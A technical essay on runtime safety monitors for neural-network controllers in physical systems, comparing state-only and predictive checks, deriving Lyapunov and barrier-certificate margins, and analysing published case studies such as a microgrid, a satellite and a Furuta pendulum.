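A predictive check delays the learned controller's action while the monitor computes where that action would lead. A state-only check evaluates V only at the present state. It can run while the learned controller is still computing its action, and it works even if the monitor has no access to that action. But the system can move too far before the next check, as in the earlier case where one action took x from 0.8 to 1.199.

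### One action or every action

A state-only check is sound if two things are true for every state in the tested set and for every action that the actuators allow:

- The system breaks no safety limit during the next control period.
- The state at the end of that period is recoverable.

If the system also starts in a recoverable state, the usual induction shows that it is in one at every check.

If we know nothing about the learned controller, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If an allowed action at some state in the tested set leads to an unrecoverable state, a badly trained network may propose that action there, and the monitor will let it through.

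A predictive check only has to be correct for one state and one proposed action. A state-only check doesn't use the action, so it has to be correct for every possible action, including those that a well-trained controller would never choose. The designer therefore has to prove in advance, for the whole tested set, what a predictive monitor tests in each period.

The tested set must be smaller than the set of recoverable states. In the worked example, holding u = +1 eventually drives x past 1 from any state with |x| < 1, so the monitor cannot use the simpler option of a single set within those bounds that no action can leave. The check works only because the fallback takes over after one period of bad actions.

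Restricting the learned controller's actions makes the condition easier to satisfy. A simple limiter between the network and the actuator keeps those actions within a narrow range, whatever the network outputs. The fallback can still use the full range. Engineers could instead try to prove that the network's output always stays within the narrow range, but they would have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network.

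### The limit in the worked example

If x starts at b and the learned controller applies u = +1 for one period of length T, the state ends at eᵀ(b + 1) − 1. This is below 1 if

b < 2e⁻ᵀ − 1.

The fallback also holds each command for one period, but it still recovers from every state with |x| < 1 as long as T is below ln 3, or about 1.10. So a state-only check is sound for limits on |x| up to 0.902 when T = 0.05 and up to 0.637 when T = 0.2. If a limiter keeps the learned controller's output between −0.5 and 0.5, the limit for T = 0.2 rises to 0.728.

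A state-only check works better here with the less accurate of the two estimates. The estimate |x| ≤ 0.95 is a valid inner estimate, and a predictive monitor could use it safely, but as the limit in a state-only check it fails even at T = 0.05, because full input from 0.95 takes the state to 1.05. The coarse estimate |x| ≤ 0.5, from the quickest certificate, works for periods up to ln(4/3), or about 0.288.

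These limits require knowing that the true edge is at 1. If the engineer has certified only |x| ≤ 0.8, testing |x| ≤ 0.5 is provably sound for periods up to ln 1.2, or about 0.182. If |x| ≤ 0.5 is the largest certified set, the test has no proven margin for any period.

### Calculating the margin

With several state variables, the engineer can measure the margin with the Lyapunov function. Suppose the set V ≤ c is certified and all its states satisfy the safety limits. Let L be the fastest rate at which V can rise anywhere in this set under any allowed action:

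L = max of ∇V(x) · f(x, u), over all x with V(x) ≤ c and all allowed u.

In one period V can then rise by at most d = LT, so the monitor tests

V(x) ≤ c − d.

A bound that holds only inside V ≤ c can be used without circularity to prove that the state stays there. The state must reach the edge of the set before it can leave, and the bound applies until then. If V starts at c − d, it takes at least a full period to reach c.

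The bound holds at every instant and for every allowed action, so it also covers a controller that changes its action partway through a period. Yang and colleagues had to exclude such mid-period changes for their predictive monitor.

In the worked example with V = x² and c = 0.64, V rises fastest at x = 0.8 with u = +1, at a rate of 2 × 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.88. For T = 0.05, d = 2.88 × 0.05 = 0.144, so the monitor tests whether V ≤ 0.64 − 0.144 = 0.496, or |x| ≤ 0.704. The table compares this limit with the exact ones, all rounded down.

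| Control period | Exact limit, true edge at 1 | Exact limit, certificate to 0.8 | Limit from c − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.902 | 0.712 | 0.704 |
| 0.1 | 0.809 | 0.628 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.637 | 0.473 | 0.252 |

For short periods, the simple formula is only slightly stricter than the exact limit. For long periods it is much too conservative, because it assumes that V rises at its maximum rate throughout, although V rises more slowly closer to the equilibrium. Beyond T = 0.222, d is larger than c and no state passes, while the exact limit stays positive up to T = 0.587. An engineer who needs a less conservative limit can compute the reachable sets offline, where there is plenty of time.

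### Checking every k periods

The same argument applies to a monitor that checks only every k periods, or one whose switch takes effect only after k periods. The learned controller can then choose k actions in a row, so the bound must cover every sequence of k actions. Because L already covers every action at every instant, the monitor can test V ≤ c − kd.

In the worked example, the worst input sequence is full input throughout, so the exact limit for k periods is 2e⁻ᵏᵀ − 1. With T = 0.05, the limit is 0.902 for one period, 0.809 for two and 0.557 for five. Because 0.5 is below the five-period limit, a monitor that tests |x| ≤ 0.5 needs to check only every fifth period.

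The monitor can also schedule its next check at each check. Even under full input, the state needs at least ln(2/(1 + |x|)) time units to get from x to the edge. From 0.2 that is 0.51, so the monitor can let the learned controller run unchecked for ten periods of 0.05. Close to the edge it has to check every period, and beyond 0.902 it has to switch away from the learned controller.

### Predicting only near the edge

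A state-only monitor intervenes whenever the state is in the outer band, where V is between c − d and c, even if the proposed action is harmless. In the worked example with T = 0.05 and a certificate for |x| ≤ 0.8, this band covers |x| from 0.704 to 0.8. The monitor would therefore take over from a learned controller that was safely holding the state at 0.75 with u = −0.75.

A tiered monitor avoids this by predicting only in the outer band:

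1. If V ≤ c − d, it accepts any allowed action without a prediction.
2. If V is between c − d and c, it predicts the next state and accepts the action only if the prediction stays within the limits and ends in V ≤ c.
3. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback.

When the state is 0.75, the tiered monitor accepts u = −0.75, which keeps the state there, and rejects u = +1, which would move it to 0.840. If the prediction is exact, the tiered monitor makes the same decisions as a monitor that always predicts, because every action in the inner zone would have passed the prediction check.

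A tiered monitor reduces the average computing time but not the worst-case time. The processor must still be able to complete a prediction within one period, because the state may be in the outer band. If it can't, the monitor has to switch to the fallback throughout the band, which makes it a state-only monitor. The size of the average reduction depends on how often the system operates near the edge.

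### A polynomial instead of a reachable set

A monitor can also predict with less computation and still account for the action. Yang and colleagues computed the set of states the plant could reach in the next period. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) replaced this computation with a formula in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*.

A barrier certificate is a function h that is negative at every unsafe state and satisfies dh/dt ≥ −σ(h) under the fallback, where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The inequality limits how fast h can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as h does, so under the fallback a system that starts in the set h > 0 stays there. A Lyapunov estimate V ≤ c gives such a function, h = c − V. Damare and colleagues call a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe forever from that state, whether or not the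 system also converges.

They want to know what h will be one period later if the learned controller's action u is applied. The chain rule gives the time derivatives of h at the present state, and a Taylor polynomial extrapolates from them:

ĥ(x, u) = h + h′T + h″T²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾Tⁿ/n!

The polynomial leaves out the higher-order terms. By Taylor's theorem, the resulting error is at most

λ(u) = max |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| Tⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!,

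where the maximum is over a box of admissible states given by the operating limits. This bound holds only if the state stays in the box for the whole period. So Damare and colleagues calculate how far each variable can rise or fall in one period under u, and move the sides of the box inwards by those amounts. From any state in the smaller box, the system can't leave the original box before the next check.

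The monitor switches to the fallback if ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0 or if the state is outside the smaller box. By the theorem, a system that follows this rule from a recoverable state stays safe forever.

The worked example uses h = 0.64 − x², T = 0.1, x = 0.75, a polynomial of degree two and the box |x| ≤ 1. For u = −0.5, the three terms are 0.0775, −0.0375 and −0.0025, which add up to 0.0375. The error is at most 0.0028, so h is certain to be positive at the end of the period. The state can fall by at most 0.15 or rise by at most 0.05, so the smaller box runs from −0.85 to 0.95 and contains 0.75. The monitor therefore accepts the action. For u = +1, the lower bound on h is −0.233, so the monitor switches. An exact prediction would accept every action up to u = −0.275, and this method accepts those up to −0.285, so the approximation rejects few additional actions.

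### Gaps in the switching proof

The proof uses ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) as a lower bound on h throughout the period, but ĥ(x, u) approximates h only at the end. Suppose a cart that must stay below position 1 is at 0.99, moving outwards at a speed of 0.5 and braking at 10. After 0.05 time units it is at 1.0025, and after 0.1 it is back at 0.99. If the period is 0.1, a test at the end misses the violation. The monitor can avoid this by using the lowest value of the Taylor polynomial over the whole period, which is easy to find because time is the polynomial's only variable.

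The other gap occurs when control returns to the learned controller. Damare and colleagues hand control back when h is at least m times the amount it would change in one period at its present rate, and the state is well inside the box. They call this rule heuristic and say that it doesn't affect safety. But like the algorithm of Jäger and colleagues, their published decision logic doesn't test the learned controller's first action after the return, so for that one period the return rule acts as a state-only check. The rule uses the present rate of change, not the worst rate under any action.

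In the worked example with T = 0.05 and m = 2, the rule returns control to the learned controller at x = 0.75. If the controller's first action is then u = +1, the state goes to 0.840, outside the certified set. Testing the first action like any other would prevent this, and so would a return rule based on the worst rate. Damare and colleagues mention such a rule but reject it because it might leave the fallback in control for too long.

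The error bound λ may be too small, because it was computed with fmincon, a MATLAB routine that can stop at a local maximum.

### The microgrid tests

A microgrid is a small power network with its own sources, such as solar panels, batteries and diesel generators, that can run with or without the main grid. Damare and colleagues trained a neural network to control the voltage of the solar panels' inverter. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard design that adjusts the voltage in proportion to changes in power. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts, and the control period was 3.2 milliseconds.

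The tests covered three configurations on RTDS, a real-time simulator that the power industry uses. The barrier certificates were polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms. The network ran on a computer off campus, and a round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, so each action arrived one period late. The delay can reduce performance, but the safety argument still applies if the monitor tests the late action against the current state.

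One test of whether the monitor switches too early replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs with a Taylor polynomial of degree four, the monitor switched after 127.4 periods on average. Without the monitor, the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. The monitor therefore acted about three periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the violation, at a voltage 0.46% below the limit. Some of that time may have been necessary, because the fallback has to take over some time before the violation to prevent it.

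In normal operation, the monitor never intervened in the 100 test runs for each configuration. In configuration 1, the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller.

Damare and colleagues then attacked the network, using the gradient of its training signal to search for slightly altered states at which it would propose a dangerous action. From 100,000 starting states per configuration, they found 8, 6 and 5 such states. All 19 led to a violation when the network acted alone, and none did with the monitor in place. The theory predicts this, because the monitor doesn't depend on the network's quality. However, the monitor must measure the true state, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who also falsifies its measurements.

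The network kept learning while the fallback was in control. With m = 3 or 4, the retrained network no longer failed from any of the 19 states. With m = 2, it still failed from some of them, probably because the fallback ran for shorter periods and the network got fewer new examples.

The certificates come from a simplified model, whose voltage differed from the simulator's by up to 0.21%. The switching condition does not account for this difference.

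### Looking ahead without the proposed action

A monitor can also test during operation whether every allowed action is safe from the current state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built such a monitor for a satellite approaching another. It has no access to the controller and uses only the known limits on thrust. At each step, it computes a cone containing every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time. If the cone touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the conditions of a neural barrier certificate along the part of its boundary inside the cone.

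In the worked example with T = 0.05 and the certificate |x| ≤ 0.8, a one-period look-ahead of this kind accepts exactly the states up to 0.712. A state-only check has the same exact limit, so the monitor would recalculate in every period a limit that the engineer could have calculated once. The look-ahead is worth computing when nobody can do the offline calculation. Henzinger and colleagues wanted to use certificates that were too large to verify in advance. For one of them, with eight layers of 16 neurons, a standard verifier gave no result within two hours.

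To guarantee a warning at least h time units in advance under their soundness theorem, the monitor has to predict 2ε + h ahead, where ε is the time between observations. One ε covers the calculation, and the other covers the wait until the next result is ready. The theorem also requires every calculation to finish within ε.

In the tests, the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, with a control interval of 100 milliseconds and a look-ahead of up to 200 steps. But the theorem requires a limit on how long the slowest step takes. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the monitor needs more computation when the system operates near the boundary of the certified region, where a late warning also does the most harm.

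If the prediction leaves out the action, looking far ahead produces many warnings. In the worked example, full input takes the state from the equilibrium to 1 in 0.693 time units, so a monitor that looks further ahead than that raises an alarm at every state. In the satellite tests with the eight-layer certificate, the monitor reported problems in 5 of 323 runs with a look-ahead of 40 steps and in 164 with 200 steps. These warnings concern flaws in the certificate somewhere within the cone, not collisions.

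### Splitting a large set into small ones

Even a state-only check can be slow if the set has a complicated shape. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) studies a robot that patrols a building. Each area has an uncertainty value that falls while the robot observes the area and grows while the robot is elsewhere. No value may exceed its limit.

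With two areas, the full safe set consisted of 610 polytopes (shapes with flat sides) and took 3,319 seconds to compute. Nenchev and Sotiriadis also computed a separate set for each area, using only the robot's position and velocity and that area's uncertainty. These sets had 12 and 18 polytopes and took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds to compute. The monitor accepts a state only if it passes the tests for all the areas. These tests took 0.03 milliseconds per step, compared with 1 millisecond for the full set.

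Both figures are for membership tests, so the saving comes from the split, not from leaving out a prediction. The split loses nothing because the uncertainty in one area doesn't affect the others. If smoke could drift from one area to the next, the monitor would have to treat those areas together. For a real robot in a labyrinth with ten areas, the test took 0.3 milliseconds, and computing the full set was infeasible.

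Nenchev and Sotiriadis define each set as one that the system can't leave under any allowed input. No state strictly meets this definition, because a robot that may choose any velocity can drive off the map. Their computed sets aren't empty, so the calculation presumably stopped after a limited number of rounds or used a weaker condition. After k rounds, such a calculation gives the states from which the robot stays within its limits for k periods, whatever it does. That is enough for an early warning, but it doesn't guarantee that a fallback can recover afterwards.

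One suggestion is to wait for several failed tests in a row before raising an alarm, so that measurement noise doesn't cause false alarms. A monitor that waits for m failures leaves the learned controller in charge for m periods after the last passed test, so it needs the margin for m periods rather than one.

### Replacing an optimisation with a network

Some monitors have no fixed fallback and search for a safe plan over many steps in every period. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, solved this planning problem offline for millions of states and used the results to train a neural network to estimate how badly the best plan from a given state would violate the constraints. The online monitor predicts a single step and evaluates the network at the predicted state. If the value is zero or less, the monitor accepts the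 action. Otherwise, it solves two small optimisation problems to find a replacement.

For a simulated miniature race car with five state variables, the quick test took 0.26 milliseconds on average, and finding a replacement took 37 milliseconds. The original method, which plans 50 steps ahead, took 500 milliseconds. The model's time step was 20 milliseconds, so the quick test fits easily within it, but an override on this implementation would arrive almost two time steps late. This speed required 20 hours of computing on 48 processor cores to produce the training data and 2.2 hours to train the network.

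The approximation also weakens the guarantee. Didier and Zeilinger prove that, under certain conditions, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set, but not that it stays in the safe set itself. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the network's largest error. If the network's value for a state is too low, the monitor can wrongly classify that state as safe.

Errors in the other direction cause unnecessary interventions. The exact function is zero throughout the safe set, so even a small positive error there makes a safe action fail the test. In a pendulum example with a deliberately crude network, the total magnitude of the interventions inside the safe set was 9.3 times that of the exact method. Didier and Zeilinger then changed the training data so that the function was negative inside the set, which left room for error and reduced the factor to 3.5.

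### What a full prediction costs

Leaving out the prediction makes sense only if it takes a lot of computation, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) tested a monitor with full online reachability on a spacecraft simulator that floats on air bearings. A person with a joystick acted as the untrusted controller and tried to point a laser into a forbidden ring.

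Ten times a second, the monitor predicted the spacecraft's motion for 0.6 seconds under the joystick command and then for 15 seconds under the fallback, allowing for any disturbance within a stated range. It accepted the command if every possible path avoided the ring and ended in a small certified set. Each check required 156 reachable sets, which together took about 1 millisecond to compute, or 1% of the control period. The method is fast because it encloses each reachable set in a box and finds all the boxes by simulating a single system with twice as many variables once. But the researchers first had to derive a function specific to this spacecraft's equations, and boxes can be a poor fit for other systems.

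The table gives the average times. The groups used different computers and systems, so it is more useful to compare each time with the control period of its system than with the other times.

| Check | System | Time per step | Control period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in ten small sets | Patrol robot | 0.3 ms | 100 ms | Nenchev and Sotiriadis |
| One-step prediction and a network | Miniature race car | 0.26 ms | 20 ms | Didier and Zeilinger |
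| The same, when the action fails | Miniature race car | 37 ms | 20 ms | Didier and Zeilinger |
| Full plan over 50 steps | Miniature race car | 500 ms | 20 ms | Didier and Zeilinger |
| Look-ahead over 200 steps, any input | Satellite | under 16 ms | 100 ms | Henzinger and colleagues |
| Reachable sets over 15.6 seconds | Spacecraft simulator | 1 ms | 100 ms | Abate and colleagues |

On the spacecraft simulator, a state-only check would have freed about 1% of the processor's time but confined the operator to a much smaller set of states. For the race car, computing the full plan takes 25 control periods, so the monitor has to use a shortcut.

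A monitor can also predict less without weakening its safety guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a monitor that simulates random sequences of future actions from the predicted next state. If at least one sequence is safe and ends with the robot at a standstill, the monitor accepts the proposed action and stores that sequence as a backup. Otherwise, it follows the sequence it stored earlier. Sampling fewer sequences therefore leads to more interventions, but not to more accidents as long as the model is exact.

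Using fewer samples can add relatively few interventions. In a test over all positions in a field of obstacles, the monitor intervened at 4,717 positions with 379 samples and at 4,549 with 7,569, a reduction of less than 4% for about twenty times as many samples.

A precomputed test also requires the engineer to know the unsafe states in advance. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* deals with a one-tenth-scale racing car that shares the track with other cars. The monitor computes the reachable sets of its own car and its opponents online, and switches if its own car's set overlaps an opponent's. It assumes that each opponent keeps its speed and direction for the short time covered. A fixed limit on V could not replace this calculation, because the unsafe states move with the other cars.

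## A pendulum monitor that left the prediction out

Nesti and colleagues used a state-only check on a real Furuta pendulum without calculating a margin for it. They write that a guarantee requires predicting the next state, but they left the prediction out because time was short, the estimate was coarse and nothing had gone wrong in their experiments.

### The pendulum and its controllers

A motor turns the pendulum's arm. The manufacturer's product page, Quanser's *Rotary Inverted Pendulum*, lists the arm as 21.6 centimetres long and the rod as 33.7. Sensors measure only the two angles, and software works out how fast they are changing.

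A swing-up controller pumps energy into the hanging rod until it is nearly upright. The linear fallback then balances the rod, multiplying each of the four deviations from equilibrium by a fixed gain and adding the results. Once the state is close enough to equilibrium, a neural network takes over.

The network has 769 parameters, with four inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and a single output, the motor command. Nesti and colleagues trained it in simulation with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. In each of 250 generations, it tested 50 candidate networks and used the better half to produce the next 50. Each trial lasted up to 4 seconds and included random pushes. It ended early if the rod leaned more than 20 degrees or the arm turned more than 45 degrees from its starting point. The networks scored points for every step the trial lasted, minus a small penalty for large motor commands.

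Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that balancing a pendulum doesn't require a neural network. They chose a pendulum because it moves quickly and so tests the timing of their design.

### Isolating the network

Everything runs on a single chip, but a hypervisor (a program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines) isolates the network from the safety functions. The network runs under Linux in one virtual machine. The second virtual machine runs the monitor and the fallback under a small real-time operating system, reads the sensors and drives the motor. The network receives the state and sends back a proposed command, which the second machine can use or ignore.

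If Linux crashes or falls behind, the monitor detects that no fresh command has arrived and switches to the fallback. An attacker who takes over the Linux side still has no direct access to the motor. This isolation supports one condition of the safety proof, that the monitor and the fallback always run correctly. The design relies on the monitor's test of the state when the network sends a harmful command on time, which isolation does not prevent.

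### The instability index

The inner estimate is an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, with P chosen to make its volume as large as possible. Nesti and colleagues call xᵀPx the instability index, which is 0 at the equilibrium and 1 at the edge of the estimate.

The monitor checks the index of the current state every 2 milliseconds, but the motor command changes only every 4 milliseconds. If the index has reached 1, the monitor hands control to the fallback until the index is below 0.1. Nesti and colleagues chose this return level by experiment. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from equilibrium, 0.1 corresponds to about 32% of the distance to the edge.

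In one test, someone gave the pendulum a strong push and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the state back, and the network then resumed control.

### The argument for leaving out the prediction

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one wrong command could take the state past the true edge, and that the monitor would have to test the predicted next state to rule this out. They give three reasons for not doing so:

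- The system has strict timing and resource constraints.
- The ellipsoid is typically a coarse under-approximation of the region of attraction.
- The failure never occurred in their extensive experiments.

They also advise other designers to take the prediction into account, so they don't present the omission as good practice. The 2026 journal version by Nesti and colleagues keeps both the argument and this advice.

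The timing constraint is a reason to omit the prediction, but it does not affect whether omitting it is safe. The case for safety therefore depends on the coarse estimate and the experiments.

### Was there really no time?

Nesti and colleagues published the shortest and longest times for each step, from 10,000 samples.

| Step | Shortest (microseconds) | Longest (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.789 | 2.387 |
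| Send the state to the network | 1.697 | 3.693 |
| Read the network's command | 1.694 | 3.179 |
| Compute the instability index | 0.174 | 0.382 |
| Decide which controller acts | 0.113 | 3.124 |
| Full round trip through the network | 288.579 | 3,975.657 |

The longest times for the first five steps add up to less than 13 microseconds, or 0.3% of the control period. Predicting one step with a linear model, x′ = Ax + Bu, takes 20 multiplications, and computing the index takes another 20. Predicting the next state and computing its index should therefore add less than a microsecond. A nonlinear model would take longer because of its sines and cosines, but predicting a single 4-millisecond step would still be a small calculation. The monitor would need to store 20 numbers for A and B.

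The network's late commands are a more serious obstacle. A predictive check cannot start until the command has arrived, and the slowest command in 10,000 control periods took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds. The remaining 24 microseconds are enough for a linear prediction if the processor is free then. But 10,000 periods last only 40 seconds, and Linux doesn't guarantee that a later command won't be slower.

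The monitor could avoid this by rejecting any command that arrives after, say, 3.9 milliseconds, much as it already rejects stale ones. Or it could hold each command until the start of the next period and test it against the newly measured state. The extra delay might make the network balance the rod less well, but it would leave plenty of time for the test.

The timing argument is stronger against a full reachability analysis, which Nesti and colleagues describe as resource-intensive. Bak and colleagues ported their reachability algorithm to embedded hardware and showed that it can run on small processors, though not always within a few milliseconds. But the check that Nesti and colleagues say is required is a one-step simulation, and their measurements suggest that it would have fitted in the time available.

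### Does a coarse estimate leave room in every direction?

The ellipsoid is probably much smaller than the true region. Nesti and colleagues took their method from Seto and Sha's 1999 study of an inverted pendulum. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) call this method pessimistic because its region stops where the fallback reaches the actuator's limits and because that region must be an ellipsoid.

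Their own monitor enlarged the inverted pendulum's usable region by 227%, and the largest possible gain in their simulations was 247%. Because the pendulum has four state variables, a 247% gain in volume would extend the region about 36% further in every direction if spread evenly.

The gap between the ellipsoid and the true region of attraction is unlikely to be even. In *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026) study a two-wheeled balancing robot and point out that the region of attraction of a nonlinear system with constraints is generally not convex. The ellipsoid may come close to the region's edge on some sides and stay farther from it on others, like a circle inside a long rectangle.

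The optimisation enlarges the ellipsoid until a constraint stops it, which makes close contact more likely. If that constraint is the motor's limit, the fallback can probably still recover from states somewhat further out, as it does between 0.5 and 1 in the worked example. If it is a safety limit, such as the furthest the arm may turn, there is no margin beyond the point of contact. Nesti and colleagues don't list the constraints they used, so we can't tell which case applies.

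They also describe an index close to 1 as a sign that the system is "close to an unrecoverable instability". That is literally true only if the estimate is not coarse, because with a coarse estimate a state with an index of 1 may still be far from unrecoverable. The index measures the distance to the edge of the ellipsoid, so it can't show whether the estimate is coarse.

### What the boundary sampling tested

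Nesti and colleagues checked the ellipsoid by simulating the fallback from states on its boundary, which is sensible because any trajectory that leaves the ellipsoid has to cross the boundary. They repeated the test with the model's parameters changed by 5%, since a real pendulum never matches its model exactly. With a grid size of 0.05, they found no misclassified state.

The description calls an unsafe state classed as safe a "false negative", but then uses "false positives" for the same error when it reports the search. The context makes clear that the search was for states in the ellipsoid from which the fallback can't recover.

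The test is useful evidence, particularly because Seto and Sha's method uses a linear model and the pendulum is nonlinear. But the grid size has no stated units, and if it applies to angles in radians, neighbouring points are 2.9 degrees apart, with nothing tested in between. Such tests also require someone to decide when a run has gone on long enough, a weakness that Bak and colleagues mention.

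A finer grid would have been practical here. Bak and colleagues calculate that testing every combination of 100 values for each of 11 variables would take 317 million years, even at a microsecond per simulation. At the same speed, four variables would take 100 seconds.

Nesti and colleagues say the result confirms that the ellipsoid is a coarse under-approximation, although they add that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. The result supports the claim that the ellipsoid lies inside the true region, but it is much weaker evidence that the estimate is coarse, because an ellipsoid that ends just short of the true edge could produce the same result.

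Passing the test with 5% variation does show that the true edge of the unchanged system lies some distance beyond the estimate. Suppose we test the estimate |x| ≤ 0.9 from the worked example with the instability 5% stronger and the actuator 5% weaker. The true edge moves from 1 to 0.95/1.05, or about 0.905, so the fallback still recovers from 0.9 and the estimate passes. But with a control period of 0.1, full input in the wrong direction takes the state from 0.9 to 1.10 in one period, and no input can bring it back.

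The boundary test missed this because the fallback was in control from the start of every run. In the failure that Nesti and colleagues describe, the network acts first. With a small change, their program could have tested for it by starting at each boundary state and holding the motor at full voltage for one control period before starting the fallback. Doing this once in each direction would only have doubled the number of simulations.

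### What the experiments tested

The experiments used a network that had learned to balance the rod. A test of the omission needs the state to be near the edge of the ellipsoid while the network pushes hard in the wrong direction. A well-trained network rarely does this, so even many ordinary runs may include few relevant cases. Nesti and colleagues show one intervention, but they don't report how many occurred or the highest index reached before the fallback took effect.

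A two-sample moving average also smoothed the network's output. It roughly halves the effect of one wild command after a normal one, but two wild commands in a row go through at full strength.

Nesti and colleagues tested their other machine, a wheeled rover, more severely. Its monitor lowers the speed limit as the rover nears an obstacle. To check the distances, they replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the top speed of about 3 metres per second and drove the rover at a wall, and the rover stopped in time. The equivalent test for the pendulum would be to apply full voltage when the index is just below 1.

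The rover also shows why the software that limits a command should run on the safe side. The network's normal output can't exceed 1 metre per second, and Nesti and colleagues relied on this when they chose smaller safety distances at the sides. In a simulated attack, they doubled the output from outside. The rover finished the course without a safety stop, but the network's output could then exceed 1 metre per second.

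### The missing premise

Justifying a state-only check also requires showing that no voltage the motor can receive will take the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid past the true edge before the fallback takes over. Neither the coarse estimate nor the absence of failures shows this.

The time before the fallback takes over may be longer than one control period. In the published task list, the control task reads the sensors every 4 milliseconds, and the monitor runs before it when both are due. If the monitor gets its measurements from the control task, the following sequence is possible:

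- **0 ms:** The control task measures a state just inside the ellipsoid and applies the network's command.
- **4 ms:** The monitor runs first, still sees the old measurement and leaves the network in charge. The control task then measures a state outside the ellipsoid but applies another command from the network.
- **6 ms:** The monitor sees the new measurement and switches.
- **8 ms:** The control task applies the fallback's command.

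The network's commands could then cause damage for two full periods, or for only one if the monitor takes its own measurements. It is unclear from the published description whether the monitor does.

We can roughly estimate the distances from the length of the rod. With the arm held still, the lean of a uniform rod 33.7 centimetres long grows by a factor of e about every 0.15 seconds. The same growth takes one time unit in the worked example, so a control period of 4 milliseconds corresponds to T = 0.026. The limit for a state-only check is then 0.947 for one period and 0.897 for two. The estimate would only have to end 5% or 10% short of the true edge, so it is plausible that Nesti and colleagues never saw a failure.

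But this assumes that the fallback uses the actuator's full strength. If the fallback uses only a fifth of that strength while the network can still use all of it, the fallback's region of attraction is |x| < 0.2. The limits are then 0.168 and 0.138, so the estimate has to end 16% or 31% short of the edge. The pendulum's true region also depends on the arm, the gains and the nonlinear terms, so these percentages can't replace a calculation for the real machine.

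### The calculation that would supply it

The pendulum monitor lacks a margin for one control period under any command. Bak and colleagues described this margin in 2014 as part of the ellipsoid method and called it a buffer.

For a linear model, the calculation takes only a few lines. Let ‖x‖ be the square root of the instability index, so that the edge of the ellipsoid is at ‖x‖ = 1. After one period the state is x′ = Ax + Bu, and therefore

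‖x′‖ ≤ g‖x‖ + m‖B‖.

Here m is the largest voltage the motor can receive, and g is the largest factor by which A can increase ‖x‖. The next state is certain to lie in the ellipsoid if

‖x‖ ≤ (1 − m‖B‖)/g.

The monitor should switch when the index exceeds the square of the right-hand side. If the right-hand side is negative, no state passes, and the design needs a shorter period, a lower voltage limit or a predictive check. For two periods, the engineer repeats the calculation with the smaller ellipsoid as the target.

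In the worked example with T = 0.05 and a certificate for |x| ≤ 0.8, g is 1.051 and m‖B‖ is 0.064. The limit is therefore |x| ≤ 0.712, or 89% of the way to the edge, which matches the exact limit found earlier.

For the real pendulum, the engineer would also have to bound the difference between the linear model and the nonlinear equations over one period, and prove that the ellipsoid is an inner estimate of the region of attraction for the nonlinear equations. The value of m has to come from a limit that the safe side enforces. Quanser's *Rotary Servo Base Unit* gives a nominal motor voltage of 6 volts, but this rating does not stop the software from commanding more.

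The margin must also cover errors in the measured state. The sensors divide a full turn into 4,096 steps of about 0.09 degrees. If the software calculated speed from two readings taken 4 milliseconds apart, an error of one step would change the result by 22 degrees per second. Smoothing reduces this error but adds delay.

Nesti and colleagues' design already has a setting that could provide the buffer, the index at which the monitor switches. They suggest that it could be lowered below 1 if sampling ever reveals a false safe verdict, and lowering it would also leave room for a late switch. A value of 0.8, for example, would move the switching boundary inwards by 11% in every direction. The monitor would need no prediction and no extra computing time, and the network would give up control only in the outermost states, which the pendulum rarely reaches in normal operation.

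## How model error lengthens the prediction a monitor needs

Lowering the pendulum's switching index leaves a margin for a wrong command, but errors in the model, sensors and timing use up the same margin. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists uncertain perception, incomplete models and unfamiliar operating conditions among the reasons pre-deployment tests and proofs leave a gap, and proposes the Simplex architecture to close it. But a Simplex monitor also relies on a model and sensors, so part of the gap remains in the monitor.

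### One margin, several claims on it

In the worked example with a control period of 0.05, a state-only check is sound for limits up to 0.902. If the engineer sets the limit at 0.9, the learned controller's worst action, full input, can take x from there to 0.997 in one period. That uses nearly all of the 0.1 margin between the limit and the edge at 1.

Now suppose that the plant is really dx/dt = 1.1x + u. The fallback can push the state inwards only while 1.1x is less than 1, so the edge moves to 1/1.1, or about 0.909. The limit for a state-only check becomes

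b < (2/1.1)e⁻¹·¹ᵀ − 1/1.1,

which is about 0.812 for T = 0.05. The chosen limit of 0.9 is no longer sound, because full input from 0.9 now takes the state to 1.002, and no input can bring it back from there. A margin of 0.1 would have covered the wrong parameter alone or the wrong action alone, but it cannot cover both.

Other errors reduce the limit in the same way.

| Error | State-only limit, T = 0.05 |
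|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Instability 10% stronger than in the model | 0.81 |
| Unknown push on the state of up to 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Sensor error of up to 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Switch takes effect one period late | 0.81 |
| All four together | 0.65 |

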